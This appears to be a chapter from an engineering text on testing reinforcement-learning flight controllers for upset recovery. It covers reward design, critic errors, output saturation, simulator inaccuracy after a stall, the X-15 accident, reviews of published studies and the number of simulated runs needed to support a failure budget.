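SAC trains the actor to choose commands to which the critics assign high values, so an error in the critics can become an error in the actor. If the jet earns at most 1 point per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the total future reward cannot exceed 100, excluding the entropy bonus. Suppose that in a certain stall the true values are 60 for nose-down elevator and 10 for nose-up. The two critics were trained on few stalls, and nose-up elevator earns a lot in an ordinary descent with nearly the same inputs, so they estimate 75 and 70 for nose-up. SAC uses the lower estimate,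 but 70 is still higher than the 60 for nose-down, so training pushes the actor towards the command that keeps the wing stalled.

Taking the lower of the two critics' estimates helps when the critics make different mistakes, but both learn from the same buffer and simulator, so they tend to have the same gaps. Training corrects some of these errors, because an actor that tries nose-up elevator in a simulated stall soon fills the buffer with poor results. Errors are most likely to persist in states that training seldom reaches.

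The team can use the critics to find suspect states, even though the critics do not run on the aircraft. A tester simulates a recovery, adds up the discounted rewards (including the entropy bonus if the critics were trained with it) and compares the total with the critics' estimate at the start of the recovery. If the estimate was 70 and the total is 10, the team should not trust the actor in that region of the state space either.

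### Omitted safety needs and oscillating commands

A policy can also maximise its reward and still be dangerous. Suppose the jet's reward counts only attitude errors, and two ways of recovering from a dive level the jet equally fast, but one loses 150 metres of height and the other loses 400. Both earn the same reward, so it is a matter of chance which one the policy learns. Adding a term for height is not straightforward, because a harder pull-out saves height but raises the g-force on the wings and the people inside. The team should record height lost, g-force, airspeed and angle of attack in every simulated recovery, whether or not the reward includes them.

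Oscillating commands often come from a similar omission. The jet's inertia smooths out the effect of rapid elevator movements, so a reward based on attitude hardly distinguishes a steady command from one that jumps back and forth around the same average. Reversing the command at every step moves the elevator by only 0.2 degrees and mostly wears the actuator. A slower oscillation is more dangerous. At one cycle a second, the elevator has a quarter of a second to move from neutral to each extreme, enough time to reach 5 degrees. If the jet naturally pitches up and down at about that frequency, each swing of the elevator can add to the pitching motion.

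### Saturated outputs

SAC's tanh function keeps each output between −1 and 1, but a command within that range can still be wrong. Suppose another aircraft's wake yaws the jet to 30 degrees of sideslip 400 metres above the ground. The wing has not stalled, and the pilot presses the recovery button. The draft design domain for recovery limits height, pitch and bank but not sideslip, so the jet is inside the domain even though training never went beyond 10 degrees of sideslip.

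The out-of-range input drives the value before tanh on the elevator channel to 3:

tanh(3) = (e³ − e⁻³) / (e³ + e⁻³) = 0.995

The output is 99.5% of its limit, in the nose-down direction, so each step moves the elevator by 0.995 × 0.2 = 0.199 degrees. If the sideslip persists, the elevator reaches its 20-degree stop after 101 steps, or about one second. The jet is now diving towards the ground even though every output was within its limit, because the limit restricts only how fast the elevator moves, not how far it moves in total.

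Saturation also makes the policy less responsive to its other inputs. The slope of tanh at 3 is 1 − 0.995², or about 0.01, compared with 1 at zero. If the growing pitch error lowers the argument of tanh from 3 to 2, the output falls only from 0.995 to 0.964, and the elevator keeps moving the wrong way at almost full speed.

A saturated output is sometimes correct, since recovering from a stall may require full nose-down elevator quickly. Testers should therefore look for outputs that stay near the limit while the upset worsens.

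### Missing information about airflow and spin direction

The jet's policy receives only the current measurements and surface commands, and after a stall these may not be enough to determine the right command. Suppose the airflow separates from the wing when the angle of attack rises past 15 degrees, but reattaches only when the angle falls below 12. At 13 degrees, the wing may be stalled or not, depending on whether the angle was last above 15 or below 12. Engineers call this dependence on the past hysteresis. Adding angle of attack to the policy's inputs would help with many stalls but would not distinguish these two cases. The policy would also need recent measurements, or a network with a memory.

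In a spin, the direction of rotation determines which way the rudder should move. The jet's policy receives the yaw rate, so in a steady spin its inputs include the direction. But at the start of a spin the jet may swing one way and then the other, so a single reading can have the wrong sign for the rotation that follows. The policy must also have learned to use the yaw rate. If every spin in training turned left, it has never been trained to recover from one to the right.

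For each mechanism, the table gives a sign that testers can observe and a possible entry for the hazard log. The entries use the hazards from the STPA work: stalled flight (H-1), descending too close to the ground (H-2) and excessive force (H-3).

| Mechanism | Observable sign | Hazard-log wording |
|---|---|---|
| State rare or absent in training | Few or no training steps near this state; a small change of input reverses the command | In a stall, the policy commands nose-up elevator because training contained no stalls. [H-1] |
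| Wrong critic estimate | Predicted reward far above the reward earned | In a nose-low stall, the policy holds nose-up elevator because both critics overrated it. [H-1] |
| Omitted safety need | High reward while an unrewarded quantity passes its limit | The policy recovers from a dive too slowly to clear the ground because the reward ignored height. [H-2] |
| Oscillating command | Repeated reversals while the error does not shrink | During recovery, the elevator cycles near the jet's natural pitching frequency and the loads grow. [H-3] |
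| Saturated output | Output stays near ±1 as the surface runs to its stop | At 30 degrees of sideslip, the policy drives the elevator fully nose down at low height. [H-2] |
| Missing information | Two simulated states with the same inputs need different commands | At the start of a right spin, the policy applies right rudder and prolongs the stalled rotation. [H-1] |

Each entry describes the harmful behaviour and the conditions in which it occurs, so a tester can try to reproduce it. The first three also give the suspected cause. An entry that read only "The network is unpredictable in stalls" would be true but too vague to test. One recovery can show several mechanisms. The sideslip example combines a missing state with a saturated output, and fixing only the saturation would leave a slower version of the same wrong command.

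### Why aerodynamic models lose accuracy after a stall

Adding stalls and spins to the training runs helps only if the simulator represents them properly. At small angles of attack, air follows the surface of the wing, and the forces change fairly smoothly with angle, rotation and control movement. Engineers can measure these effects separately and add them. Cunningham, Shah and colleagues, in *A Generic T-tail Transport Airplane Simulation for High-Angle-of-Attack Dynamics Modeling Investigations*, describe a model of this type. Its rolling moment, leaving out the spoilers and a few other terms, is

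C_l = C_l(α, β) + ΔC_l(aileron) + ΔC_l(rudder) + C_lp · p̂

Here α is the angle of attack and β the sideslip. C_l is the rolling moment, scaled so that it can be compared across speeds and aircraft sizes, and p̂ is the roll rate, scaled in a similar way. C_lp describes how strongly the air resists the roll. Each term comes from a table of measurements, and the simulator interpolates between entries.

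After a stall, the air separates from the wing and breaks into eddies, so small changes in angle can alter the forces sharply. The aerodynamic tables also tend to lack measurements there. According to *Dynamics Modeling and Simulation of Large Transport Airplanes in Upset Conditions*, by Foster, Cunningham and colleagues, manufacturers typically test only to just beyond the stall, and test sideslip only up to the angle of attack that triggers the stall warning. The tables are rectangular, so engineers fill in the missing entries by extrapolation or estimation. In some accidents, aircraft have gone far beyond the measured region.

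The NASA and Boeing team tested scale models of an airliner in wind tunnels, at angles of attack up to 85 degrees and sideslip angles up to 45 degrees either way, and compared the results with the data in an existing training simulator. The simulator kept elevator effectiveness constant above 20 degrees angle of attack, which greatly overstated it because the tail sits in the wing's wake. The simulator also overstated the aircraft's pitch stability between 20 and 30 degrees, and understated it above 30.

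A policy trained in a simulator that overstates control effectiveness would learn too weak a correction. Suppose the simulator makes a jet's elevator twice as effective in a deep stall as it really is. The policy learns that 12 degrees of nose-down elevator is enough, but the real jet needs 24 degrees, and its elevator stops at 20. Further training in the same simulator would not reveal the problem.

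The rudder also loses effectiveness, by about 66% at 30 degrees angle of attack in the wind tunnel, so a yaw correction that needs 10 degrees of rudder in normal flight would need roughly 29. Foster and colleagues found that a stalled aircraft can roll with no sideslip and all its controls centred, perhaps because one wing stalls before the other. A simulator that assumes perfect symmetry does not reproduce this roll. When the team oscillated a model in roll for forty cycles at 40 degrees angle of attack, the rolling moment differed from one cycle to the next. The usual modelling method keeps only the average, so the simulated stall is more repeatable than the real one.

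Small wind-tunnel models tested at low speed underestimated a full-size aircraft's lift around the stall, but agreed well with flight data at higher angles of attack, where most of the flow has separated anyway. This scale error is therefore largest near the stall, which an aircraft must pass through to recover.

Cunningham and colleagues studied an airliner with rear engines and the horizontal tail on top of the fin, a layout common on business jets. In their preliminary simulation, the aircraft pitched up by itself as the stall developed if the automatic stick pusher, which normally forces the nose down, was switched off. Their engine model assumed ideal airflow at the inlet, but at high angles of attack the air can become distorted enough to reduce or cut off thrust. If the pilot must add power to recover, a simulation in which the engine always responds could show a recovery that would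 fail in the real aircraft.

Foster and colleagues concluded that wind-tunnel measurements could make simulators much better at reproducing upsets. Cunningham and colleagues worked on their model while the FAA was preparing rules that required airline pilots to practise full stalls in simulators from 2019. But a simulator good enough for a pilot to recognise a stall may be too inaccurate for a policy that trains on it for a million steps, because the policy can come to depend on details that a pilot would never notice.

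### The Turkish Aerospace recovery system

Turkish Aerospace trained its SAC recovery policy on a flight model of the Hürjet, the company's jet trainer. Demir and colleagues gave the policy the same inputs and outputs as the classical controller to make the comparison fair. The policy moves the stick for the elevator and ailerons but does not control the rudder or throttle, because the company's experts judged that it could recover without them. SAC did better than the two other learning algorithms the team tried.

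The first reward covered only roll and flight path. For an error e and a scale s, the score for each angle was

score = 1 − (e/s) / (1 + e/s) = 1 / (1 + e/s)

The published weights were 0.25 for roll and 0.75 for flight path, so perfectly level flight scored 1. The formula rewards small improvements near level flight much more than large ones far from it. If the published roll scale of 0.157 is in radians (9 degrees), rolling from upside down to 170 degrees of bank raises the roll score only from 0.048 to 0.050, while the last 9 degrees before level raise it from 0.5 to 1.

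The commands oscillated under this reward. A penalty smoothed them, but too heavy a penalty could stop the policy from acting. The low discount factor may explain the inaction, though Demir and colleagues do not discuss this. It was 0.9, far below the usual 0.99. Suppose a correction takes ten steps, incurs a penalty of 0.3 points a step, and afterwards raises the reward by 0.5 points a step. Discounted to the first step, the penalties total 1.95 points and the gain is 1.74, so doing nothing scores higher. With a penalty of 0.1 a step, the total falls to 0.65 and the correction becomes worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gain would be about 45 points and even the heavier penalty would hardly matter. A policy that does nothing in an upset would be a failed recovery (FC-3) with no alarm, so the team should check for this whenever it changes the penalty or the discount factor.

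Demir and colleagues next tried a sequential reward, in which the score for one angle depended on how well the policy had corrected the other. Neither order produced an acceptable policy, even after an automated search for better training settings, and the trained policies could not correct the flight path without correcting the roll. Multiplying the scores may have contributed to the failure. If the flight-path score is 0.1, even perfect roll control receives only a tenth of its normal reward, so the policy gets little guidance early in training.

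Demir and colleagues added a −2 g limit to reduce the pilot's exposure to negative g, which explains why their policy levels off from a steep climb while banked past 90 degrees. With the wings level, ending the climb requires pushing the nose down, which lifts the pilot out of the seat. Past 90 degrees of bank, pulling the stick back lowers the nose and presses the pilot into the seat. This maneuver suits a trainer with a strapped-in pilot and plenty of height, but a pilot who disconnects the policy halfway through takes over an inverted aircraft.

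The paper describes its final reward in two incompatible ways. In one passage, the roll score depends on the flight path, as it did in the sequential reward that had failed. According to another, the sequential reward gave no significant improvement, and a reward based on simple errors, with penalties for command changes and g-load, worked best. Anyone maintaining a hazard log for this policy would need to know which reward was used to train it.

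Demir and colleagues published two recoveries alongside those of the classical controller. Both started in a climb.

| Start | Result | Classical controller | SAC policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll −100 degrees, flight path 45 degrees up | Wings level | About 8 s | About 6 s |
| | Flight path level | Not fully reached | About 8 s |
| Roll −30 degrees, flight path 60 degrees up | Wings level | About 12 s | About 8 s |
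| | Flight path level | Not fully reached | About 10 s |

In the first recovery, the classical controller exposed the pilot to negative g and the SAC policy did not. The paper also mentions negative g in the second recovery, but its wording leaves it unclear which controller produced it.

The company's own experts also compared the controllers over the whole range of starting states and judged that the policy recovered faster. They considered recovery speed the most important measure, but it is a weak measure of safety when the aircraft has little height to lose. The policy also trained on stalls and spins, but neither published recovery starts in one. Its ability to recover from spins is especially uncertain because pilots normally stop the rotation with the rudder, which the policy does not control.

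The paper gives no failure rate and no hazard analysis. Two successful recoveries chosen at random would, by themselves, be compatible with a failure rate of up to 78% at 95% confidence. The invented jet's budget for FC-3 is one failure in 1,000.

### The F-18 spin study

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario*, Sayyed, Konar and Sinha (2026) trained a policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) to recover an aircraft from a fully developed spin. They simulated an F-18 modified for research at high angles of attack. Unlike SAC, PPO has no replay buffer and learns only from flights by the current policy. It also limits how much each update can change that policy.

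The policy received more useful inputs than the Citation's policy did, including airspeed, angle of attack, sideslip and flight-path angle. It controlled the elevator, ailerons and rudder while the throttle stayed fixed. Training ran for 6,000 simulated flights of up to 200 seconds each, or at most 333 hours in total. The reward penalised rotation. When the aircraft was rotating slower than about 10 degrees a second, the reward also penalised the distance from a target angle of attack and added a bonus for getting very close to the targets for angle of attack, sideslip and bank.

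In the published test, the aircraft began at an angle of attack of 71 degrees, rotating left at about 92 degrees a second and falling almost vertically. It spun for 30 seconds before the policy took over at about 8,500 feet. The policy stopped the rotation and reduced the angle of attack to its target of 17 degrees. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet (1,200 metres) during the recovery.

Losing that much height would be fatal from a low start. The policy would fly the same recovery at 3,000 feet and hit the ground, because neither its inputs nor its reward include height. The commands also chattered, switching rapidly back and forth, which Sayyed and colleagues attribute to a reward with no penalty for changing the commands. Demir and colleagues had to fix the same omission.

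Sayyed and colleagues compared the learned policy with a sliding-mode controller, a conventional nonlinear method that drives the aircraft towards a chosen relationship among its motions and holds it there. They call the policy's performance satisfactory by comparison, but they don't report the sliding-mode controller's recovery time or height loss. This comparison is far from enough to support their conclusion that deep reinforcement learning can match any highly tuned traditional controller.

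They also say that the policy generalises to upsets that were not in its training, but the only starting condition they describe in detail is the left spin. A simple test would be to turn it into a right spin by reversing the signs of the sideslip, bank, roll rate and yaw rate. A policy that has learned to recover in both directions should give the mirror-image rudder and aileron commands. If it fails, it has learned to recover from spins in only one direction, despite hundreds of hours of training.

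The reward also relies on symmetry. Sayyed and colleagues left out continuous penalties for sideslip and bank because they expected symmetry to return both to their normal values once the rotation slowed. The wind-tunnel tests on the airliner model showed that symmetry can disappear after a stall. The F-18 may behave differently, but a team applying the same reward to a business jet would first need to check that the symmetry assumption holds.

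### The X-15 accident

Neither recovery policy has a published flight record, so the best evidence of how an automatic controller behaves in a real upset comes from a much older system, the MH-96 adaptive controller on one of the three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised its gain (the strength of its response to an error) until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then held the gain near that point. This gave the pilot a similar response in dense air and in the thin air at the edge of space, without a table of gains for each condition.

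The controller flew 65 times, and pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system for flights out of the atmosphere and back. But the gain often strayed from its intended value. Large commands could saturate the electronics and mask the small oscillation that the controller used to set its gain, so the gain rose too far. The control surfaces could move at only 26 degrees a second. When the controller commanded faster movement, the surfaces lagged, and corrections arrived too late to damp the motion. Pitch and roll also shared the same horizontal tail surfaces, so a large pitch command could leave no roll control, as happened briefly on two flights.

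On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took off on the aircraft's last flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the sequence. One minute after launch from the carrier aircraft, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. The nose drifted to the right. Adams switched to a separate control stick without disengaging the MH-96, and he probably misread an instrument that had two display modes. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) reports that the aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5. After three turns it came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, and after another 17 seconds the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

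NASA's accounts differ slightly on how the controller contributed to the aircraft's break-up. The 1971 report attributes the break-up to motions in pitch, roll and yaw that continued because the saturated controller could no longer damp them. Barshi and colleagues attribute it to structural loads from the rapid oscillation of the control surfaces. Either way, the controller was one of several contributors. Barshi and colleagues hold that the electrical disturbance started the accident, and that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the first and only one in aerospace to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

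Unlike the jet's frozen policy, the MH-96 had no neural network or reward, and it changed its gains during the flight according to a rule that engineers had written by hand. The jet's weights cannot change in flight, so the accident is a closer precedent for a controller that learns online. However, a frozen network's effective gain still depends on its inputs, so it can respond strongly to an error in one state and weakly in another, as the tanh example shows. If that gain is too high in an upset and the elevator cannot keep up, the jet could start to oscillate.

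Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams could probably have prevented the final oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he changed sticks, about a minute before he reported the spin. By the time the control surfaces began to oscillate, he was upside down in a dive and had 17 seconds left to work out that the controller was the problem.

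## Searching for failures in simulation

Most entries on the jet team's list of dangerous commands are still guesses about what the policy might do. In a simulator, the team can fly thousands of upsets, crash as often as it needs to and see exactly what preceded each crash. The numbers for the jet are still illustrative.

### A procedure for the search

1. Choose the parameters to vary and their ranges.
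2. Write down what counts as a failure before running any test.
3. Sample starting conditions from the ranges and fly the policy from each.
4. Search more closely around every failure to find where it begins.
5. Reproduce the failure and find its cause.
6. Enter the conditions and the cause in the hazard log.

For the recovery function, the parameters include height, airspeed, angle of attack, sideslip, pitch, bank, the three rotation rates, ice and payload position. Their ranges should extend beyond the design domain, because the pilot can press the recovery button outside it. A run fails if the jet hits the ground, goes outside −1 to +2.5 g, stalls a second time or has not levelled off after 20 seconds.

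This definition should not copy the reward. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested a learned controller that spins a reversing car through 180 degrees. Earlier work had reported 90.11% success on dry asphalt from a single starting condition. The 2026 study varied the weather, the starting state and the controller's switching thresholds, and accepted a run only if the car turned 180 degrees, give or take 10, and had stopped spinning and sliding when the controller handed back control. Only 16.9% of 1,152 simulated runs passed. This result does not show how often the controller would fail in normal use, since many runs used thresholds far from the trained ones.

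The effect of the pass criterion is easier to interpret. The test software's built-in score measured the heading over the whole run, including the time after hand-over, and allowed an error of 25 degrees. By that score, the best threshold setting had a 54.2% success rate. No run at that setting passed the stricter test, because the car was typically at about 158 degrees at hand-over and reached its target only by coasting afterwards. A loose test of the jet could likewise count a recovery as the policy's success when the aircraft's natural stability had completed it.

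Suppose a run of the jet at 400 metres fails with 30 degrees of sideslip, while an otherwise identical run with 10 degrees succeeds. The team repeatedly tests the midpoint between the closest failure and success. Runs at 20 and 15 degrees fail and a run at 12.5 succeeds, so the boundary lies between 12.5 and 15 degrees. To test whether the sideslip input causes the failure, the team repeats the 30-degree run but feeds the policy a false sideslip of 10 degrees. If the policy stops driving the elevator nose down, the team can record the input, the boundary and the likely cause in the hazard log. The likely cause is that training never included sideslip above 10 degrees.

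Some failures come from the test itself. In the car study, every run that began half a second after the software placed the car in the scene failed, most likely because the suspension was still settling. A team should check whether a real vehicle could start in such a state. Repeating a failure with a smaller simulation time step will also expose some numerical errors. Chandra Shekar and colleagues also checked the effect of time of day, which should not have affected the manoeuvre, and the pass rate barely changed (16.8% by day and 17.0% at night).

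### Choosing the test cases

A grid search tests every combination of chosen values. It is easy to repeat and shows how parameters interact, but six parameters with ten values each need a million runs, and a failure can lie between grid points. In the car study, switching out of the turn later helped at one reversing speed but prevented success at another, so varying one parameter at a time would have missed this interaction.

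Chandra Shekar and colleagues also tried a search that started at the extremes of each range and then followed the boundary between passes and failures. It used 631 runs instead of 1,152 and found 181 of the 195 passing cases, but missed two small groups of them. For the jet, failures should be the rare cases, so the same search could miss a small region where the policy crashes the jet.

Random sampling draws each case from a stated distribution, so it can estimate a failure rate for that distribution. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* used test sets of 1,000 simulated flights each. In one set, a randomly chosen actuator stuck at a random moment in one of nine positions, some of which were absent from training. In another, an actuator oscillated for 1 to 10 seconds, a type of fault also absent from training. Choosing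 faults with equal probability gives good variety, but real actuators may jam more often in some positions than in others, so the results do not directly give a failure rate in service.

Importance sampling draws dangerous cases more often than they occur, then corrects for this with weights. If p(x) is the real frequency of an upset x and q(x) its frequency in the test, the estimated failure rate from N runs is

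(1/N) · Σ 1(x) · p(x) / q(x)

where 1(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Suppose one real upset in 20 is a stall, but the jet's team makes half of its 2,000 runs stalls. Each stall then has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. If ten stalls end in failure and every other upset succeeds, the estimate is 10 × 0.1 / 2,000, or one failure in 2,000. The team must know the real frequencies, and q must not be zero anywhere that a failure could occur.

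Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system could fail. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it as a reinforcement-learning problem in which an adversary chooses disturbances, such as gusts or sensor noise, at each step. An earlier team tested a prototype collision-avoidance system by using the method to find the most likely flight paths to a mid-air collision.

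One scoring method gives the adversary a bonus for causing a failure and adds the logarithm of each disturbance's probability. If gusts are normally distributed, a gust of z standard deviations lowers the score by z²/2 compared with no gust. If either one gust of 3 standard deviations or three gusts of 2 would defeat the jet's recovery, the penalties are 4.5 and 6. The single gust is therefore e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely, so the team should examine it first. The method does not add up the probabilities of all the ways to fail, so it does not give a total failure rate.

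An adversarial agent can also search for the most damaging disturbance, regardless of its likelihood. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), the adversary altered the simulated aerodynamics. Over 1,000 trials per configuration, the learned controller outperformed a conventional switched controller against both this adversary and random changes. Tests against an adversary show how a controller copes with hostile conditions, but not how often it would fail in real weather, because the adversary ignores how likely each disturbance is.

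| Method | What it is good at finding | Probability claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Interactions and boundaries among a few parameters | None by itself; each point needs a real-world frequency |
| Random sampling | Common failures | A failure rate, with a confidence bound, for the sampled distribution |
| Importance sampling | Rare failures in regions already under suspicion | A weighted failure rate, if the real frequencies are known |
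| Adaptive stress testing | Likely sequences that end in failure | The relative likelihood of the sequences it finds |
| Adversarial agent | Severe weaknesses | None for normal operation |

Each method still needs a way to recognise a wrong result. *Gimitest* (2026) presents a tool for testing learned policies. The tool includes metamorphic testing for cases where the right answer is unknown or hard to compute. The tester changes the input in a way that should change the output predictably. The mirrored-spin check proposed for the F-18 policy is a metamorphic test.

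### The Gremlin study

*Enhanced Safety Through AI* (Koopman and Zammit-Mangion, 2024) used an adversary to train and challenge a controller. The controller, the "Angel", controlled the elevator and thrust of a simulated Airbus A320. The adversary, the "Gremlin", shifted the Angel's angle-of-attack reading by up to 10 degrees in either direction. The Gremlin earned a reward when the aircraft stalled, meaning that its angle of attack exceeded 15 degrees and lift began to fall.

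Both agents learned with Proximal Policy Optimization. The Angel was rewarded mainly for reaching a target altitude and airspeed. In early experiments it exploited this by flying just below the stall, so the researchers added a small reward for a lower angle of attack. They trained the Angel alone for 80 rounds of 256 simulated flights before adding the Gremlin. The Angel then needed about 150 rounds to overcome the Gremlin's interference.

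The stall tests compared this Angel with one trained without the Gremlin. The table gives averages over 100 runs at each of four altitudes. Regaining a target meant coming within about 12 knots of the target speed or 200 feet of the target altitude.

| Angle-of-attack sensor | Gremlin in training | Time above 15 degrees | Speed regained | Altitude regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | No | 0.53 s | 100% | 32% |
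| Healthy | Yes | 10.23 s | 90% | 82% |
| Fixed random error | No | 0.48 s | 87% | 16% |
| Fixed random error | Yes | 9.92 s | 89% | 76% |
| Reading drifts steadily down | No | 35.16 s | 0% | 16% |
| Reading drifts steadily down | Yes | 10.15 s | 93% | 77% |

Training with the Gremlin helped greatly when the reading drifted. It also made the Angel regain its altitude more often, although the greatest height lost with a healthy sensor stayed at about 1,400 feet. But with a healthy sensor, the time above 15 degrees rose from half a second to ten seconds. Koopman and Zammit-Mangion emphasise that performance stayed constant whatever the sensor did, and do not discuss this increase. The Angel probably learned to rely less on angle of attack, as intended, and so responded more slowly when the reading was correct. Healthy sensors are far more common than faulty ones, so the jet's team would have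 to weigh this loss in ordinary stalls against the gain in rare sensor failures.

They also moved the centre of gravity 50 inches forward or back, which training had not included. At 32,000 feet, the Angel regained its target speed in only 47% of those runs. The published averages for this test cover only the Angel trained with the Gremlin, so they cannot show whether the Gremlin helped. The study excluded spins because of the simulator's limits and ended training flights when the angle of attack exceeded 30 degrees.

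In *Increasing predictability in the response of an AI-assisted stall recovery system* (2024), Koopman and Zammit-Mangion describe training an agent to generate stalls. They do not appear to have published a successor. Other researchers carried out the 2025 work with altered aerodynamics, which addresses a related problem.

### RL-STPA and the drone in the wind

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues designed *RL-STPA* to connect STPA's search for unsafe commands with experiments on a trained policy. Since they could not divide the network into parts with separate functions, they divided the mission into phases by time. The policy trained on the whole mission, but they tested each phase separately.

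The demonstration used a simulated quadcopter that carries a package through a forest. It had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver the package within 0.5 metres of its target. The team trained the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization for 20 million steps and divided the mission into three subtasks:

- take-off and flight between points
- obstacle avoidance
- descent and landing

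They reported results only for obstacle avoidance. The drone started at a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach a target on the other side. It succeeded in 100% of runs both in still air and in a wind of 2.25 m/s, 95% at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. In still air, replacing the tree with a cluster of three lowered the success rate to 90%. The researchers attributed the failures mainly to avoidance commands of the wrong strength.

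Testing one phase at a time showed where the policy was weak, and the wind results suggested a remedy. But a phase tested alone starts from a state the tester chose, and in a full mission the drone may reach the tree faster or at a different angle. If the jet's team tests the pull-out from a dive separately, it should start those runs from the states the policy reached after stopping a spin or rolling upright.

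Senczyszyn and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with obstacles of unchanging size and wind of up to 4.5 m/s. At that wind speed the success rate was 95%, so one attempt in 20 failed. If a delivery passed ten such trees and each attempt were independent, the drone would get past all of them only 60% of the time. The drone also violated the 0.25-metre separation in still air, where its success rate was 100%. The team had listed that violation as a hazard but did not count it as a failure.

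The 100% results are also weaker than they look. The paper gives 20 runs for the baseline but no count for the table of wind results. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate compatible with n successes at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 runs, p is about 14%. A policy that failed 14% of the time would still succeed in all 20 runs in about one of every 20 tests. If the result at 4.5 m/s was 19 successes in 20, the bound is about 22%.

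To improve the policy, the researchers added three million training steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They did not report results after retraining, citing lack of space, so the paper does not show whether the changes worked. Even if retraining improved performance in wind, it could have worsened performance in still air, much as the Gremlin's training slowed recovery with a healthy sensor.

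### Testing the budget of one failure in 1,000

The same formula gives the number of runs the jet needs. To support a failure rate of at most 0.001 at 95% confidence, the team needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

or about 3,000 independent recoveries without a failure. At a minute each, that is 50 hours of simulated flight. If the team reserves half of the budget for hardware, the number of runs doubles to about 6,000. Should one run fail, the original budget would need about 4,740 runs in total, provided that the team had planned for this possibility in advance.

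To pass reliably, a policy needs a true failure rate far below the permitted rate. If it fails once in 2,000 runs on average, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. At one in 10,000, the chance rises to 74%.

The team must keep these runs separate from its search. Cases chosen because they looked dangerous do not represent ordinary upsets, and successes recorded before retraining came from a different policy. A pass is also weaker evidence when the team has made many attempts. Suppose the team trains ten policies, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 upsets, gives each one 3,000 fresh runs and keeps any that gets through without a failure. Each policy has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The team should therefore record every attempt, including the failed ones.

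The runs must also be independent. A frozen policy started twice from the same state in the same simulated weather produces the same flight, so the second run adds no evidence. If 3,000 runs are tiny variations on 30 upsets, they may provide little more evidence than 30 runs, which would leave a bound of 9.5%. *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026) compares three controllers for a fixed-wing drone in simulation. All three fly through matched conditions, which makes the comparison fair, but the paper does not count the matched runs as independent flights.

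The sample must also represent the upsets that lead pilots to press the button. If the test contains no stalls, even 3,000 successes cannot rule out the earlier case of a policy that fails in every stall, and therefore in 5% of upsets. The importance-sampling example included plenty of stalls but only 1,000 of the other upsets, which make up 95% of real cases. Its estimate of one failure in 2,000 is within the budget, but even with no failures in those 1,000 runs, the upper bound on their failure rate is 0.3%.

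The formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate in the simulator. The real jet might crash in some upsets where the simulator shows a recovery, and the share of such upsets could add to the real failure rate. If that share is 0.005, or one in 200, the total could reach 0.006, six times the budget.

### Measuring simulator error

A simulator can be accurate for typical flights and wrong for extreme ones. An example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares real and simulated delays in a communications network. The simulated average is 18% too low, but the simulated 95th percentile, which only the longest 5% of delays exceed, is 33% too low. The jet's team should make the same comparison for height lost, g-force and angle of attack, since these determine whether a recovery passes.

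The car study checked its simulator against two real manoeuvres. The real car turned through 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, close to the simulated average of 181.6. Peak sideways acceleration averaged 17.0 m/s² in the accepted simulated runs, but the real car reached only 1.55 and 4.88 m/s². Peak roll averaged 0.25 degrees in simulation, compared with 2.63 and 1.94 degrees in the real car. The real car was slower, which explains part of the difference in acceleration. But the simulated car cornered harder, so it should also have rolled more. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension was too stiff. They conclude that heading change and sideslip carry over to the real car, although the evidence for sideslip is weaker because they calculated it from the heading instead of measuring it.

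*Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Neumark, 2025), a master's thesis from Delft, examines how a SAC controller for a Cessna Citation II might transfer from simulation to reality. It reports no flight tests, despite the phrase "sim-to-real transfer" in its subtitle. Neumark trained the policy on a simple linear model of the aircraft's pitching motion, then used a more detailed nonlinear simulator in place of the real aircraft. Earlier researchers had validated that simulator's underlying model against flight data.

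The second simulator also included sensor noise, bias and delay, a lag in the elevator and a limit of 20 degrees a second on its speed. Only the lag had been present in training. Neumark measured tracking error as a percentage of the target:

error = Σ |target pitch − measured pitch| / Σ |target pitch|

A second measure, control activity, was the average rate at which the elevator command changed. To pass, a controller needed an error below 10% and control activity below 0.1 radians a second. Neumark compared a policy with a memory of earlier measurements, a policy without one and a conventional linear controller. These are the results for a sudden change of target pitch:

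| Controller | Error in training conditions | Error after transfer | Activity in training conditions | Activity after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with memory | 7.1% | 8.9% | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| SAC without memory | 8.1% | 11.5% | 0.026 | 0.39 |
| Linear | 5.6% | 55.6% | 0.045 | 0.29 |

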